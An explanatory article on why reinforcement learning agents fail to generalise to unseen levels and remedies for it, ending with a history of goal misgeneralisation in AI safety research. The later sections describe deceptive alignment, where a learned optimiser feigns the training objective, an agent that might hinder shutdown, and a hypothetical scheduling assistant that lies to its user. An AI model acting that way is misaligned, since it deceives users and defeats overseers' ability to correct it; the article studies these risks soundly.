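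An agent that could see only the scoreboard, which includes the timer, still reached the training target of 5,000 points. When the researchers blacked out the scoreboard during training, the average score on unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with IMPALA. The standard deviation between runs was about 40. Seeing the scoreboard therefore made generalisation somewhat worse, but even without it, scores on unseen levels stayed far below the training target.

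To isolate the effect, Song and colleagues kept the rules of a task fixed and changed only what the agent saw. In level θ, the agent observes

h(f(s), g_θ(s)),

where s is the true state. The function f presents the state in the same way in every level, g_θ scrambles it differently in each level, and h places the two results side by side. A policy that ignores g_θ performs equally well in every level, so any generalisation gap must come from using it.

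In the simplest version, a linear controller received 100 useful numbers and 1,000 scrambled ones. The training program could calculate exactly how each change to the controller would affect its performance, so it needed neither a critic nor random exploration. A generalisation gap still appeared, and it grew roughly with the square root of the number of scrambled inputs. With few training levels, many controllers do equally well on them, including some that use the scrambled inputs. For a one-step version of the task, Song and colleagues proved that ordinary gradient descent cannot remove the controller's dependence on those inputs.

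The choice of network matters too. In another test, the agents saw only the scrambled inputs, so they had to memorise each level to do well. A simple image network memorised 30 levels but not 50, IMPALA memorised 2 but not 5, and a larger version of IMPALA could not memorise even 2. The order is reversed when the same networks have to generalise in CoinRun, where the largest does best. This is an effect of *inductive bias*, the tendency of a network and its training method to prefer some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well.

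Supervised networks can also rely on misleading backgrounds, but in reinforcement learning the agent's own behaviour can create extra misleading cues. The timer in *Sonic* is informative because the agent reaches the same places at about the same times in every attempt. Similarly, the Pong agents that Blüml and colleagues tested in 2025 followed the opponent's paddle instead of the ball.

### Lasting effects of early training

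A classifier normally has its full training set from the start, but a reinforcement learning agent's data change as it learns. At first the agent sees only places near the start of a level, and it reaches others as it improves. The returns the critic must predict also change with the policy. If the critic learns from its own predictions for later states, its targets change even when the policy stays the same.

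*Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Igl, Farquhar and colleagues, 2020) examined whether such changes do permanent harm. The researchers ran their controlled test on image classification, because changing an agent's data would also have changed how it explored. They trained networks for 2,500 passes through a set of photographs, altering the data for the first 1,000 and using the full, correct set for the other 1,500.

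| Data in the first 1,000 passes | Final training error | Final test error |
|---|---|---|
| Full and correct | 0.17% | 14.8% |
| Random labels redrawn at each pass, gradually corrected | 0.19% | 16.8% |
| Fixed wrong labels, gradually corrected | 0.20% | 19.2% |
| A small part of the set, gradually enlarged | 0.18% | 23.4% |

All the networks reached almost perfect training scores, but the early changes left them worse at classifying new photographs. The growing data set did the most harm, and it most closely resembles the data an agent collects as it gradually reaches new parts of a game.

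Igl and colleagues think that networks keep early features that are good enough for the later data, even when better ones are available. To test this, they trained networks on altered data and then on correct data, and measured how useful the features from the first stage were for the final task. Features that supported only about 30% accuracy did little lasting harm, while features that supported about 60% led to a marked drop in final performance. This counts against the idea that the networks had lost their ability to learn, because the worst early training would then have done the most damage.

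For reinforcement learning, Igl and colleagues proposed ITER, which periodically trains a fresh network to imitate the current agent and then continues with the new network. The new network learns the agent's current behaviour without going through the agent's whole training history. Across six Procgen games with 500 training levels each, ITER improved the average test score. In Climber it did so without raising the training score. But they note that imitation by a fresh network can improve test accuracy even when the data never changed, so the Procgen results support their explanation but don't show that it accounts for the whole improvement.

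Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, trace part of the problem to temporal difference learning. In this method, the critic adjusts its prediction for one state towards the reward it receives plus its discounted prediction for the next state. Any set of predictions can be broken down into patterns across the states. Smooth patterns change little from one step to the next, and jagged ones swing up and down. For a fixed policy and a separate prediction for each state, the error in pattern i shrinks in proportion to

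exp(−t(1 − γλ_i)),

where t is training time and λ_i measures how smooth the pattern is. It is 1 for a pattern that is the same everywhere and −1 for one that reverses at every step. With γ = 0.99, the rates are 0.01 for the first and 1.99 for the second, so the critic corrects the jagged pattern about 200 times faster. If it learned directly from complete returns, it would correct both at the same rate.

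In supervised learning, networks tend to learn broad, smooth patterns first and memorise details later. Temporal difference learning pushes them to tell neighbouring states apart before they have learned the broad pattern. The order matters because smooth patterns are the easiest for a network to extend to states it has not seen.

To look for this, Lyle and colleagues trained networks on one state at a time and recorded how the predictions for other states changed. If an update affects only its own state, the network is behaving like a lookup table. DQN agents became more like lookup tables in Atari games with frequent rewards, but not in games where they received no reward. In Procgen, DAAC's separate critic behaved more like a lookup table early in training than the actors did. This is a less direct test of the theory, because Raileanu and Fergus describe DAAC's critic as learning from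 complete returns.

Lyle and colleagues also trained fresh networks to imitate finished PPO agents. The copies did significantly better than the originals on test levels in five games, including BigFish and Climber, though the effect varied a good deal from game to game. Keeping states separate can also help, by making training more stable. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022), a thesis that includes this work, describes the peculiarities of reinforcement learning as both helpful and harmful to what networks learn.

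### States the agent has not explored

A reinforcement learning agent collects its own training data, whereas in supervised learning the researcher chooses the examples. Once the agent has found a good route, it may rarely see anything else. Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023), in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, tested the effect of this without a neural network. Their agent moved around a five-by-five grid and stored a separate value for every action in every cell. In training, it always started in one corner and had to reach an adjacent corner. It was then tested from the corner diagonally opposite the goal.

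They compared two ways of exploring. The first, called ε-greedy, takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise the action with the highest estimated value. *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that this common method can take exponentially long to explore all the states. The second method chooses the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c√(log t / N(s, a)),

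where Q is the estimated return, t is the number of steps so far, N is how often the agent has tried action a in state s, and c sets the strength of the bonus. Actions that the agent has rarely tried get a larger bonus.

Both agents quickly learned the best route from the training corner. From the new corner, the agent with the bonus also reliably found the best route, while the ε-greedy agent did much worse and varied widely between runs. The ε-greedy agent still did worse at the best setting tested, which chose actions randomly 90% of the time. Neither agent processed images or shared a network with a critic, so poor exploration can cause a generalisation failure without the problems those introduce.

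The agent with the exploration bonus did best in the grid, but exploration was not the only factor. Agents that updated their estimates from whole episodes also did better than the ε-greedy agent, even though they explored in simple ways. Jiang and colleagues think this is because information about the reward reached rarely visited cells sooner.

The same thing could happen in a simplified version of the game BigFish. Suppose the nearest small fish is always above the player in training. If the agent only ever swims up, its experience fits both a rule to swim up and a rule to avoid large fish. If it had also tried a longer route to another small fish, it would have learned what to do in a test level where a large fish is above it.

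For full games, Jiang and colleagues developed EDE, which trains several predictors of return and steers the agent towards actions on which they disagree. It tries to separate uncertainty that more experience could resolve from uncertainty about which level the agent is in, and to explore using only the first. On Procgen, the average of the middle half of EDE's test scores was more than double that of the method it built on. Exploring with both kinds of uncertainty did significantly worse. Better exploration also speeds up learning on the training levels, so the higher test scores reflect that as well as any improvement in generalisation.

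### How far the causes overlap

The controlled experiments show that several of these causes can each hurt generalisation on their own. DQN repeated its wrong guesses even though it had seen the result of every action on every training picture, so better exploration would not have helped. The linear controllers relied on irrelevant inputs even though they had no critic, and the agents in the grid failed when there were no irrelevant inputs to use. Only the image classification experiments cleanly test the effect of changing data.

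In a full game the causes are much harder to separate. Training a critic to predict the remaining time can lead the network to rely on a timer or background, so the accounts of Raileanu and Fergus and of Song and colleagues can describe the same failure. Training a fresh network to imitate an agent removes old features and can also remove the critic's influence, so an improvement does not show which of the two caused the problem. None of these experiments measures how much each cause contributes to the generalisation gap in a single game.

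In Keshari's 2026 results for Heist, longer training raised the score on the training levels but hardly changed the score on unseen ones. This is consistent with the agent getting better at recognising its training levels. A lack of practice explains the result less well, although the longer runs may still have missed states that would have taught the agent something useful.

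## What makes agents generalise better?

An agent's return on new levels is its return on the training levels minus the generalisation gap. A better training method can improve the agent's play on both sets of levels, or narrow the gap. Kirk and colleagues observe that most reinforcement learning research does the first and assumes the gap will stay the same. Research on generalisation mainly tries to narrow the gap, which sometimes lowers the training score. LEEP's linked policies and DAAC's separate value network tackle problems specific to reinforcement learning. Researchers have also borrowed methods from supervised learning, enlarged the network and changed what the agent practises on.

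### Regularisation

Regularisation means changing training to discourage a network from fitting its training examples too closely. It is routine in supervised learning, but deep reinforcement learning researchers seldom used it while they were testing agents on the same levels they trained on, where there was no gap between training and test performance to narrow. Cobbe and colleagues tried several kinds of regularisation in CoinRun with 500 training levels. Without regularisation, their agent solved 99% of the training levels and 80% of new ones.

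An L2 penalty adds a cost to the training objective equal to

w × (the sum of the squares of the network's weights),

so a large weight survives only if it improves the agent's results enough to cover its cost. The best value of w was 0.0001. Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units during training, which keeps the network from depending too heavily on any one of them. It worked best when each unit had a 10% chance of being off. Both methods narrowed the gap noticeably. Dropout did less, even though the agents using it trained for twice as long.

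Cobbe and colleagues tried image augmentation, covering random rectangles of the screen with random colours, which changes the picture but not the game. They also tried batch normalisation, which rescales each value x inside the network to (x − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that value over the current batch of screens. The same screen then produces slightly different values depending on the rest of the batch, and this noise makes small details harder to memorise. Each method raised the score on new levels. Combining both with an L2 penalty did only slightly better than using one alone, which suggests that the three methods correct much the same weakness.

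Adding randomness improved generalisation more than any of the other methods tested. The researchers did this in two ways, which gave similar improvements. In one, the game sometimes replaced the agent's chosen action with a random one. In the other, they increased PPO's entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading probability over several actions. The comparison is not entirely fair, because these agents trained for 512 million steps and those with an L2 penalty trained for 256 million. But agents with dropout also trained for 512 million steps and improved less. Adding randomness to the other methods brought little further benefit, and the researchers could not identify why.

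Zhang and colleagues found that random actions do not reliably stop an agent from memorising mazes. This is compatible with randomness helping agents generalise, since an agent can memorise its training levels and still learn more that is useful on new ones. Cobbe and colleagues expected randomness to help less in games that are already unpredictable.

### Larger networks

In CoinRun, a larger network generalised better than a smaller one, even though its extra weights could store more details of the training levels, which could have made it generalise worse. The table shows the percentage of levels solved by a small network with three image-processing layers and by the larger IMPALA network.

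| Training levels | Small, training | Small, test | IMPALA, training | IMPALA, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unbounded | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 100 training levels, the larger network made no difference. With 500, it solved about 10 percentage points more of the new levels, nearly all because its generalisation gap was narrower. With 16,000, it was again about 10 points ahead, but by then the small network had almost no gap. The small network was worse at the game itself, and it did not catch up even with unlimited levels.

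IMPALA also differs from the small network in design, so these figures do not isolate the effect of size. The Procgen experiments come closer, because Cobbe and colleagues kept IMPALA's design and used two and four times as many channels in each layer, which gives roughly four and sixteen times as many weights. The larger versions learned faster and did better on unseen levels, though the gains were much bigger in some games than in others. The small network almost completely failed to learn. Larger networks may generalise better partly because they are worse at memorising, as the largest networks were in Song and colleagues' memorisation test.

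### Randomising a simulator

Robotics researchers prepare an agent for the differences between a simulator and a real machine by training it in many different simulators, a method called domain randomisation. Kirk and colleagues explain that a wider range of simulated conditions makes it more likely that reality will resemble one of them.

OpenAI used this approach in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018) to teach a robot hand to turn a block to a requested orientation. Each simulated episode had its own friction, object weight, sensor noise and other physical properties. The policy had a memory, so it could use the first few movements of an episode to infer how the hand was behaving. On the physical hand, the policy reached a median of 13 orientations in a row before it dropped the block or got stuck, compared with a median of zero for a policy trained without randomisation.

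More recently, Ai2, a research institute in Seattle, announced robot models that it had trained entirely in simulation and then used on real robots without fine-tuning.

Randomisation covers only the conditions that someone thought to vary. *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs*, an article in the newsletter Understanding Robots, describes a Fauna Robotics robot that could walk on almost every surface but had trouble on a textured carpet with extremely high friction, so the engineers bought carpets. Fetch Robotics tested its warehouse robots in a simulation where people always walked to the nearest robot. Real people did not, so the robots' software performed very differently with them. Varying the friction or lighting in the simulation would not have exposed that mistake.

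### Training on many different tasks

Domain randomisation normally keeps the task the same. In 2021, researchers at DeepMind also varied the task, in a simulated three-dimensional world called XLand. Their paper, *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, describes a generator that combined landscapes, objects, other players and goals. A goal might be to stand near a purple cube or to keep an opponent out of sight, and the agent received a description of it as input. Each agent in the final generation trained for 200 billion steps on 3.4 million different tasks. The training program kept selecting new tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the current agent.

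The researchers then tested these agents, without further training, on new tasks, including hand-designed games such as hide and seek and capture the flag. The agents earned at least some reward on almost every generated test task that a person could complete. This is a weak measure of skill, since an agent can get some reward without playing well. When the agents did not know what to do, they often moved objects around until something worked.

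DeepMind designed the successor, described in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), to learn from such attempts. The agent had several tries at each unfamiliar task, only the first of which counts as zero-shot, and its memory lasted from one try to the next. Its results improved over a few minutes of play, about as fast as those of human players, even though its network's weights stayed fixed. Larger networks and more varied training tasks both improved adaptation.

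### Synthesising data for nearby contexts

XLand's breadth required an enormous amount of computing and a simulator that could produce any task on demand. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar, 2025) instead considers an agent that can practise in only one context. It assumes that someone knows how a slight change in context would affect the physics.

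Their method starts from the Bellman equation, which defines the value of an action by what follows it:

Q(s, a, c) = the average of [reward + γ × Q(s′, a′, c)].

Q is the expected return after taking action a in state s and context c, while s′ and a′ are the next state and action. The *context-enhanced* Bellman equation keeps this form but replaces the reward and next state in nearby contexts with straight-line estimates. Let T be the rule that produces the next state and R the reward function. If the agent has recorded a step with reward r and next state s′, the estimates for a context that differs by Δc are

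estimated next state = s′ + (∂T/∂c) Δc,

estimated reward = r + (∂R/∂c) Δc + (∂R/∂s′)(∂T/∂c) Δc.

The derivatives measure how quickly each quantity changes. The reward needs two corrections because the context can affect it both directly and through the next state.

In one of Chapman and colleagues' test environments, reduced here to one dimension, the next state s′ is s + a + c and the reward is s′ × c. Suppose an agent training in context 0.3 is at 0.2 and takes the action 0.5. It arrives at 1.0 and earns 0.30. The formula estimates a reward of 0.43 for context 0.4, where the true reward is 0.44, and 0.56 for context 0.5, where the true reward is 0.60. Doubling the distance from the training context quadruples the error here, from 0.01 to 0.04.

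Chapman and colleagues prove that this holds more generally. For a fixed policy in a sufficiently smooth environment, the error in Q is at most a constant times the square of the distance between contexts. They also prove that if the approximation is close for all the policies considered, a policy that is nearly optimal under the approximate equation is also nearly optimal under the true one.

The experiments compared an agent trained only in the original context, one that also received the synthetic data, and one that also practised in accurately simulated nearby contexts, as in domain randomisation. The synthetic data worked about as well as the accurate simulations in most tests. In a task with a swinging pendulum, both consistently did better than training in the original context alone, and the synthetic data sometimes did much better than the simulations. The extra data also helped a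 simulated cheetah run at most requested speeds, but at the highest speeds the agent without it did best.

The method needs more information than most agents have. The agent must see the context, each action must have a predictable result, and the training program must have access to the derivatives. These conditions can hold when the context is friction or gravity, but not when it is a Procgen seed, because seeds 41 and 42 can produce entirely different mazes.

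### Practising in a learned world

An agent that cannot see the context, such as the strength of gravity, may be able to infer it. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* adds a small network that learns to predict the next observation from the last few observations and actions. Objects fall faster under stronger gravity, so the network has to infer the strength of gravity to predict well, and the agent can then use that information. The agent's return was up to 96.4% higher than that of agents without it. When the test conditions lay outside the training range, the agent often did better than agents given the true context.

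This method builds on a *world model*, a network that learns to predict how the environment will respond to an action. An agent can practise in these predictions, so it needs the real environment much less. *Imagined Autocurricula* (Güzel, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) trained agents that never acted in the real game before testing. For each of seven Procgen games, the researchers recorded a million steps of play on 200 levels by expert agents, half-trained agents and agents acting at random. They trained the world model on these recordings to generate the next screen from the previous four screens and actions. A separate network predicted the reward and whether the episode had ended.

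Each practice episode began from a recorded screen and continued in the world model for a limited number of steps. Half the time, the training program picked the starting screen and episode length at random. The other half, it reused earlier combinations on which the agent had done better than the critic predicted, since the agent probably still had something to learn from them. This is a rough substitute for choosing levels by regret, which would require knowing the best possible return.

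The table gives average returns on unseen levels. The first column of results shows the best of six methods that learn directly from the recordings, without a world model.

| Game | Best method without a world model | World model, random practice | World model, selected practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 5.31 | 5.36 | 6.20 |
| Ninja | 4.33 | 4.33 | 5.15 |
| Jumper | 3.92 | 4.11 | 5.78 |
| Maze | 4.32 | 4.62 | 5.41 |
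| CaveFlyer | 3.12 | 3.02 | 3.87 |
| Heist | 2.10 | 2.19 | 2.91 |
| Miner | 4.68 | 4.55 | 5.61 |

With random practice, the world model improved results little or not at all, and in CaveFlyer and Miner the results were slightly worse than those of the best method without a world model. Most of the gain, which ranges from 17% in CoinRun to 47% in Jumper, comes from selecting the practice episodes.

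The scores are still low. In CoinRun, a return of 6.20 means the agent solved 62% of new levels, while an agent that cannot see the screen solves about half. In Heist, a return of 2.91 is no better than Keshari's score for random play. Selected practice makes better use of limited recordings, but it does not make agents generalise well in the games where they struggle most to do so.

### Using broadly pretrained models as agents

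All of these agents start with almost no knowledge of the world, whereas a large language model has already learned a great deal from vast amounts of text, and usually images, before it starts on a particular task. It can also write programs, including ones that control a robot.

In November 2026, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis tested nine such models on a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes ten tasks, including playing a melody on a toy piano, making a chess move and loading a dishwasher. Each model had five practice episodes per task, each in a new scene. Its weights never changed, and it could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted ten more scenes with different rooms, lighting, layouts and task details.

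OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 test episodes on a humanoid robot benchmark, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Astra succeeded every time on the piano, the abacus and an assembly task at a conveyor belt. All nine models walked the robot to its destination in every navigation episode without moving any of the packages in the way. Reinforcement learning agents needed thousands of training levels to transfer reliably in CoinRun, a far simpler environment. The comparison is loose, because the language models brought knowledge from pretraining and did not have to learn to walk. Laurente-Ticong notes in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that a separate controller kept the robot balanced.

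The models were much worse at handling objects. They got only five dishes into the rack in 90 dishwasher episodes, and no model put any laundry into the washing machine. Every time a model succeeded in moving a box to a shelf, it squeezed the box between the robot's palms. These failures suggest a missing skill more than a failure to transfer one to a new room.

How a model controls the robot also matters. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that language models mostly failed when they drove a robot's joints directly, but could complete real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller. This is consistent with *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (2026), which found general-purpose agents sufficient for simulated manipulation tasks that depend mainly on planning.

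Longer jobs bring back the problem of compounding mistakes. Robots' Last Exam, a benchmark released in November 2026, tests whether models can complete whole workflows, such as preparing a drink in a simulated café. According to Kiến Thức's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot làm trọn vẹn công việc*, a Vietnamese news report, none of nine models completed any of the 16 workflows with a robot body. With free-floating grippers instead, Fable 5.2 completed five. It did better on short, separate tasks that began from a prepared state, completing 46 of 80. A model that can do many of the individual steps may still fail the job, because one badly placed cup can make the remaining steps impossible.

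### Why no method works everywhere

To support their view that generalisation needs assumptions, Kirk and colleagues draw an analogy to the *no free lunch* theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready proved for optimisation in 1997. It states that all search methods perform equally well on average across all possible problems. Kirk and colleagues do not prove an equivalent for reinforcement learning, but a small example shows the reasoning. Suppose an agent will face ten new levels, each with two doors and an exit behind one of them. There are 1,024 ways to place the exits. Whatever doors the agent picks, it will be right in five levels on average across all of them. A training method that raises the agent's score in some arrangements must lower it in others.

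Better methods are still worth looking for. The tasks people care about are a tiny, orderly subset of all possible tasks, and a method can improve results on all of them while doing worse on tasks nobody will ever meet. The argument rules out only methods that work without assuming anything about how new levels differ from old ones.

Each successful method relies on such an assumption. Covering parts of the screen with random colours assumes that the agent can usually do without those details. In *Heist*, where a key's colour determines which lock it opens, random colours could hide what the agent needs. Random actions do little lasting harm in a maze, but in *Sokoban* one random push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Chapman and colleagues state their smoothness assumption openly, but Kirk and colleagues find that researchers often leave theirs unstated, which makes it hard to tell why a method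 worked.

Researchers have deliberately assumed that many different screens correspond to the same underlying situation. Kirk and colleagues call an environment with this structure a block Markov decision process. A network can then learn to keep the features that affect what happens next and discard the rest. This helps when new levels change only the discarded features, such as the background, but not when the rules change.

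The choice of test tasks can also decide which method looks best. RoboDojo, a robotics benchmark, includes 42 simulated tasks. Understanding Robots found that GPT-6 Astra, an earlier OpenAI model, did very well on tasks that required general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number, but struggled with precise movements. The best specialised robot models were more precise but could not handle the variations in meaning. Astra briefly had the highest average, but a few more precision tasks might have put another model first. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* points out that Astra also had to pause for seconds before each movement, which makes it too slow for most robot work.

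Researchers judged all of these methods by return or by the share of tasks completed, and neither measure shows what an agent is pursuing. In an additional test by Artificial Analysis, seven of the nine models broke a dish at least once, although their instructions described it as fragile. Laurente-Ticong reports the breakages, but the number of broken dishes doesn't show whether a model disregarded the warning or lacked the skill to heed it. High scores can be just as ambiguous. CoinRun's coin is always at the far right, so an agent that has learned to run to the right can earn the same return as one that has learned to look for the coin.

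## Why did AI safety researchers take up the problem?

Researchers who wanted higher scores had little reason to ask whether a CoinRun agent had learned to look for the coin or only to run to the right. The difference mattered to AI safety researchers, who study how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. They were thinking about what a much more capable system might do in a situation that its training did not cover.

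### Failures in unfamiliar conditions

At first, AI safety researchers treated bad behaviour in new situations, or out of distribution, as a single problem. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper on accidents in machine learning by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, called it distributional shift. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) later described its subject as one part of this broader problem.

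The 2016 paper's running example is a cleaning robot. Harsh cleaning materials that worked well on factory floors could do a lot of damage in an office, and a robot that had never seen a pet might try to wash one with soap. Amodei and colleagues wanted a system to do well most of the time in new conditions, and to detect when it was doing badly so that it could act cautiously or ask a person. They were particularly worried about overconfidence. A speech recogniser trained on clear recordings makes more mistakes when there is background noise, but often assigns its answers just as much confidence.

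The robot with the soap might not recognise that a cat is an animal, or it might recognise the cat and be trying to clean everything in the room. Amodei and colleagues did not separate these possibilities, but Paul Christiano, a co-author of the paper, drew a similar distinction in a February 2018 blog post. He called a failure *benign* if the system performs poorly because it doesn't know how to handle a new situation, and *malign* if it continues to behave competently but pursues an unintended goal.

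Christiano did not think anyone could eliminate benign failures, and accepted that they could be catastrophic if the system controlled something dangerous. He thought malign failures were less likely and perhaps avoidable even in the worst case. A network becomes competent only through what it does in training, so whatever produces a malign failure must already be active during training, when researchers could look for it. He acknowledged that the distinction is not always clear. Suppose a system predicts what a person wants and then searches for the strategy that best fits the prediction. A small error in the prediction is a lack of skill, but it makes the system search for a strategy that serves the wrong goal.

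### Mesa-optimisation and evolution

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) described one way a network could come to have a goal that nobody gave it. They defined an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching.

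A training program is an optimiser, since it searches for network weights that give a high return. The network it produces usually isn't one, but training might produce a network that makes its own plans and chooses between them by some internal standard. Hubinger and colleagues call the training program the *base optimiser* and this kind of network a *mesa-optimiser*, using "mesa" as the opposite of "meta". The base objective is what training selects for, which in reinforcement learning is generally the expected return. The mesa-objective is the standard the network uses to choose between its plans.

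Programmers specify the base objective but not the mesa-objective. Training can produce any mesa-objective that leads to good results on the training levels, and after training, the mesa-objective alone guides the network's search. *Inner alignment* is Hubinger and colleagues' term for the problem of making the two objectives match. *Outer alignment* is the problem of making the base objective match what the programmers intended.

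Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent trained to reach a door, for a reward of 1, in mazes where every door is red. A reward of 1 for reaching anything red would have produced the same rewards in training. The agent then enters a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors. It might go to the blue door or fail to find its way at all. But it might also navigate reliably to the red objects, in which case, they write, "its capabilities might generalize while its objective does not".

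"Risks from Learned Optimization" compares learned optimisation to human evolution. To a first approximation, evolution selects organisms for how well they pass on their genes. Most organisms, such as plants, just follow heuristics that evolution has selected, but humans also make plans to reach goals, and those plans have produced things entirely new in evolutionary terms, such as computers. Human goals differ from what evolution selects for. People generally don't care how common their genes become, and some decide not to have children. In this comparison, evolution is the base optimiser and the human brain is a mesa-optimiser.

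Hubinger and colleagues offered the analogy as an illustration and, to some extent, as proof that such a mismatch is possible, but they did not expect the analogy to hold up under close scrutiny. It is weak evidence of how often training would produce a mismatch, since evolution selects genomes over many generations while training adjusts a network's weights directly. They were certain that the machine learning systems of 2019 did not produce dangerous mesa-optimisers, but did not know whether later ones would. They worried most about *deceptive alignment*, in which a capable mesa-optimiser behaves during training as if it shared the base objective.

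Goal misgeneralisation does not require mesa-optimisation. An agent could run to the right and jump over whatever is in front of it by reacting to each screen, without comparing plans, and it would still go past a coin in the middle of the level. For this reason, Shah and colleagues define the failure by what a system does and can do, and do not require it to represent a goal internally. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) points out that mesa-optimisation can also go wrong without goal misgeneralisation. A mesa-optimiser might have the right objective but pursue it by unacceptable means, as when a prediction system makes its own forecasts come true.

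The argument also holds without the evolutionary analogy. If two goals produce the same behaviour and earn the same reward in every training level, training on that reward cannot select between them. Which goal the agent learns must then depend on something else, such as the network's inductive bias.

### Separating skills from goals

In August 2019, Vladimir Mikulik, one of Hubinger's co-authors, published a short note on an idea that was not in their paper. *2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, 2019) proposed splitting robustness, which researchers usually treat as one quantity, into how well a system's capabilities carry over to new conditions and how well its objective does. The agent that gets lost in the maze with blue doors has failed on capabilities, while the agent that heads for the red objects has failed only on its objective.

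More robustness is therefore not always better. If a robot has learned the wrong goal, its owner may prefer that it become completely confused in an unfamiliar building rather than carry on competently. Mikulik admitted that there was no obvious way to measure the two quantities separately, whereas the drop in return clearly measures their combined result.

Readers of the note asked whether failures of skill could be separated from failures of goals, because any failure can be described as successful pursuit of some odd goal. One reply gave a counterexample from robotics. Some robots choose their movements by searching for a plan that scores well on a reward function that engineers wrote by hand. In a new environment, the search may be too weak to find a good plan. The robot then fails even though its goal is correct by construction, so it is more natural to blame its skills.

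### From proposals to experiments

In 2019 nobody had yet demonstrated the second kind of failure in a trained agent. Hubinger (2019), in *Concrete experiments in inner alignment*, suggested looking for agents that competently pursue a proxy outside training, partly because a clear demonstration would help persuade people that the problem was real. In a fuller proposal, Hubinger described training an agent to reach the end of mazes, where there is always a green arrow. Researchers would then put the agent in a larger maze with the arrow somewhere else, to see whether it could still navigate and whether it had learned to seek the end or the arrow.

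Hubinger also warned against making the experiment too artificial. If researchers make two rewards identical in training on purpose, they shouldn't be surprised when the agent learns the wrong one. Ideally, the environment would be natural enough to contain many proxies that nobody had deliberately added.

A few days later, Matthew Barnett proposed a maze with keys and chests. The agent earns reward only for opening chests, and each chest uses up one key. Keys are scarce in training and chests are plentiful, so collecting every key in sight is a good strategy. In the test, keys are plentiful and chests are scarce. Barnett compared this to the human appetite. Calories were scarce for our ancestors, and people still crave them now that food is abundant, which sometimes harms their health. To make the result easier to interpret, Barnett suggested comparing the trained agent with two hand-programmed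 ones, one ideal for collecting keys and the other for opening chests.

Hubinger thought the experiment would need a network that searches internally. Rohin Shah, then at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, had a similar proposal but thought internal search was unnecessary, because learned rules of thumb can also carry over to new situations. The experiments that followed demonstrated the failure without testing whether the agents searched internally.

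A team at AI Safety Camp, a programme where people do research projects in teams, eventually did the work. *How teams went about their research at AI Safety Camp* lists its members as Jack Koch, James Le and Jacob Pfau, with Lauro Langosco as an outside collaborator. Lee Sharkey also joined the project, suggested using Procgen and came up with the CoinRun experiment. The team took one of its maze experiments from Hubinger's proposal and the keys and chests from Barnett's. In each environment, the agents largely kept their skills but pursued something other than what they had been rewarded for.

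The team published these results in June 2021, hoping to convince machine learning researchers outside the safety community. A well-known clip from a boat-racing game, in which an agent goes round in circles collecting points and never finishes the race, had drawn attention to reward misspecification. The team wanted their own clip to draw attention to failures in agents trained with a correct reward. Shah, who had since moved to DeepMind, featured the work in the weekly Alignment Newsletter.

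### How the name changed

The team originally called these "objective robustness failures", the term Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey used in a 2021 presentation, *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The team avoided "inner misalignment" because many readers associated it with mesa-optimisation, which the team had not demonstrated. They were not satisfied with their own term either, and invited other researchers to discuss it.

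Part of the difficulty was that researchers framed the problem in two ways. Some asked whether the model's objective matched the training objective. Others, including Shah, asked how the model would behave outside training. In this second framing, talking about goals helps predict behaviour, but researchers don't have to find a goal inside the network first.

Shah proposed the name "goal misgeneralisation". Langosco and colleagues adopted it for the 2022 version of their paper, to prevent confusion with reward misspecification and avoid having two names for the same thing. Shah and six colleagues at DeepMind also used it in a paper that year, which extended the idea from reinforcement learning to any learning system and added examples, including one in an agent that other researchers had built for a different purpose.

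### Why a wrong goal could be worse than a lost skill

Much of the earlier work on unintended goals concerned faulty reward functions. The red-door example shows why a correct reward might not solve the problem. The designers wanted the agent to reach doors and rewarded it for doing so, but their training levels did not rule out another goal.

A competent agent with the wrong goal can also do more damage than an incompetent one. In one of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent followed a misleading guide and built up a large negative score, when doing nothing would have left it near zero. Langosco and colleagues argue that incompetence creates only a risk of accidents, whereas a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its skills to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes. Mikulik adds that such an agent might hinder attempts to shut it down if its skills include dealing with people.

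Shah and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary scheduling assistant. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, it learns to arrange Alice's social life, which mostly means booking restaurants. During the pandemic, Alice asks for a video call. The assistant understands the request but has learned the goal of arranging meetings in restaurants, so it tries to change her mind by falsely telling her that vaccinated people can't catch the virus. A less capable assistant with the same goal might make an unwanted booking, which Alice could cancel.

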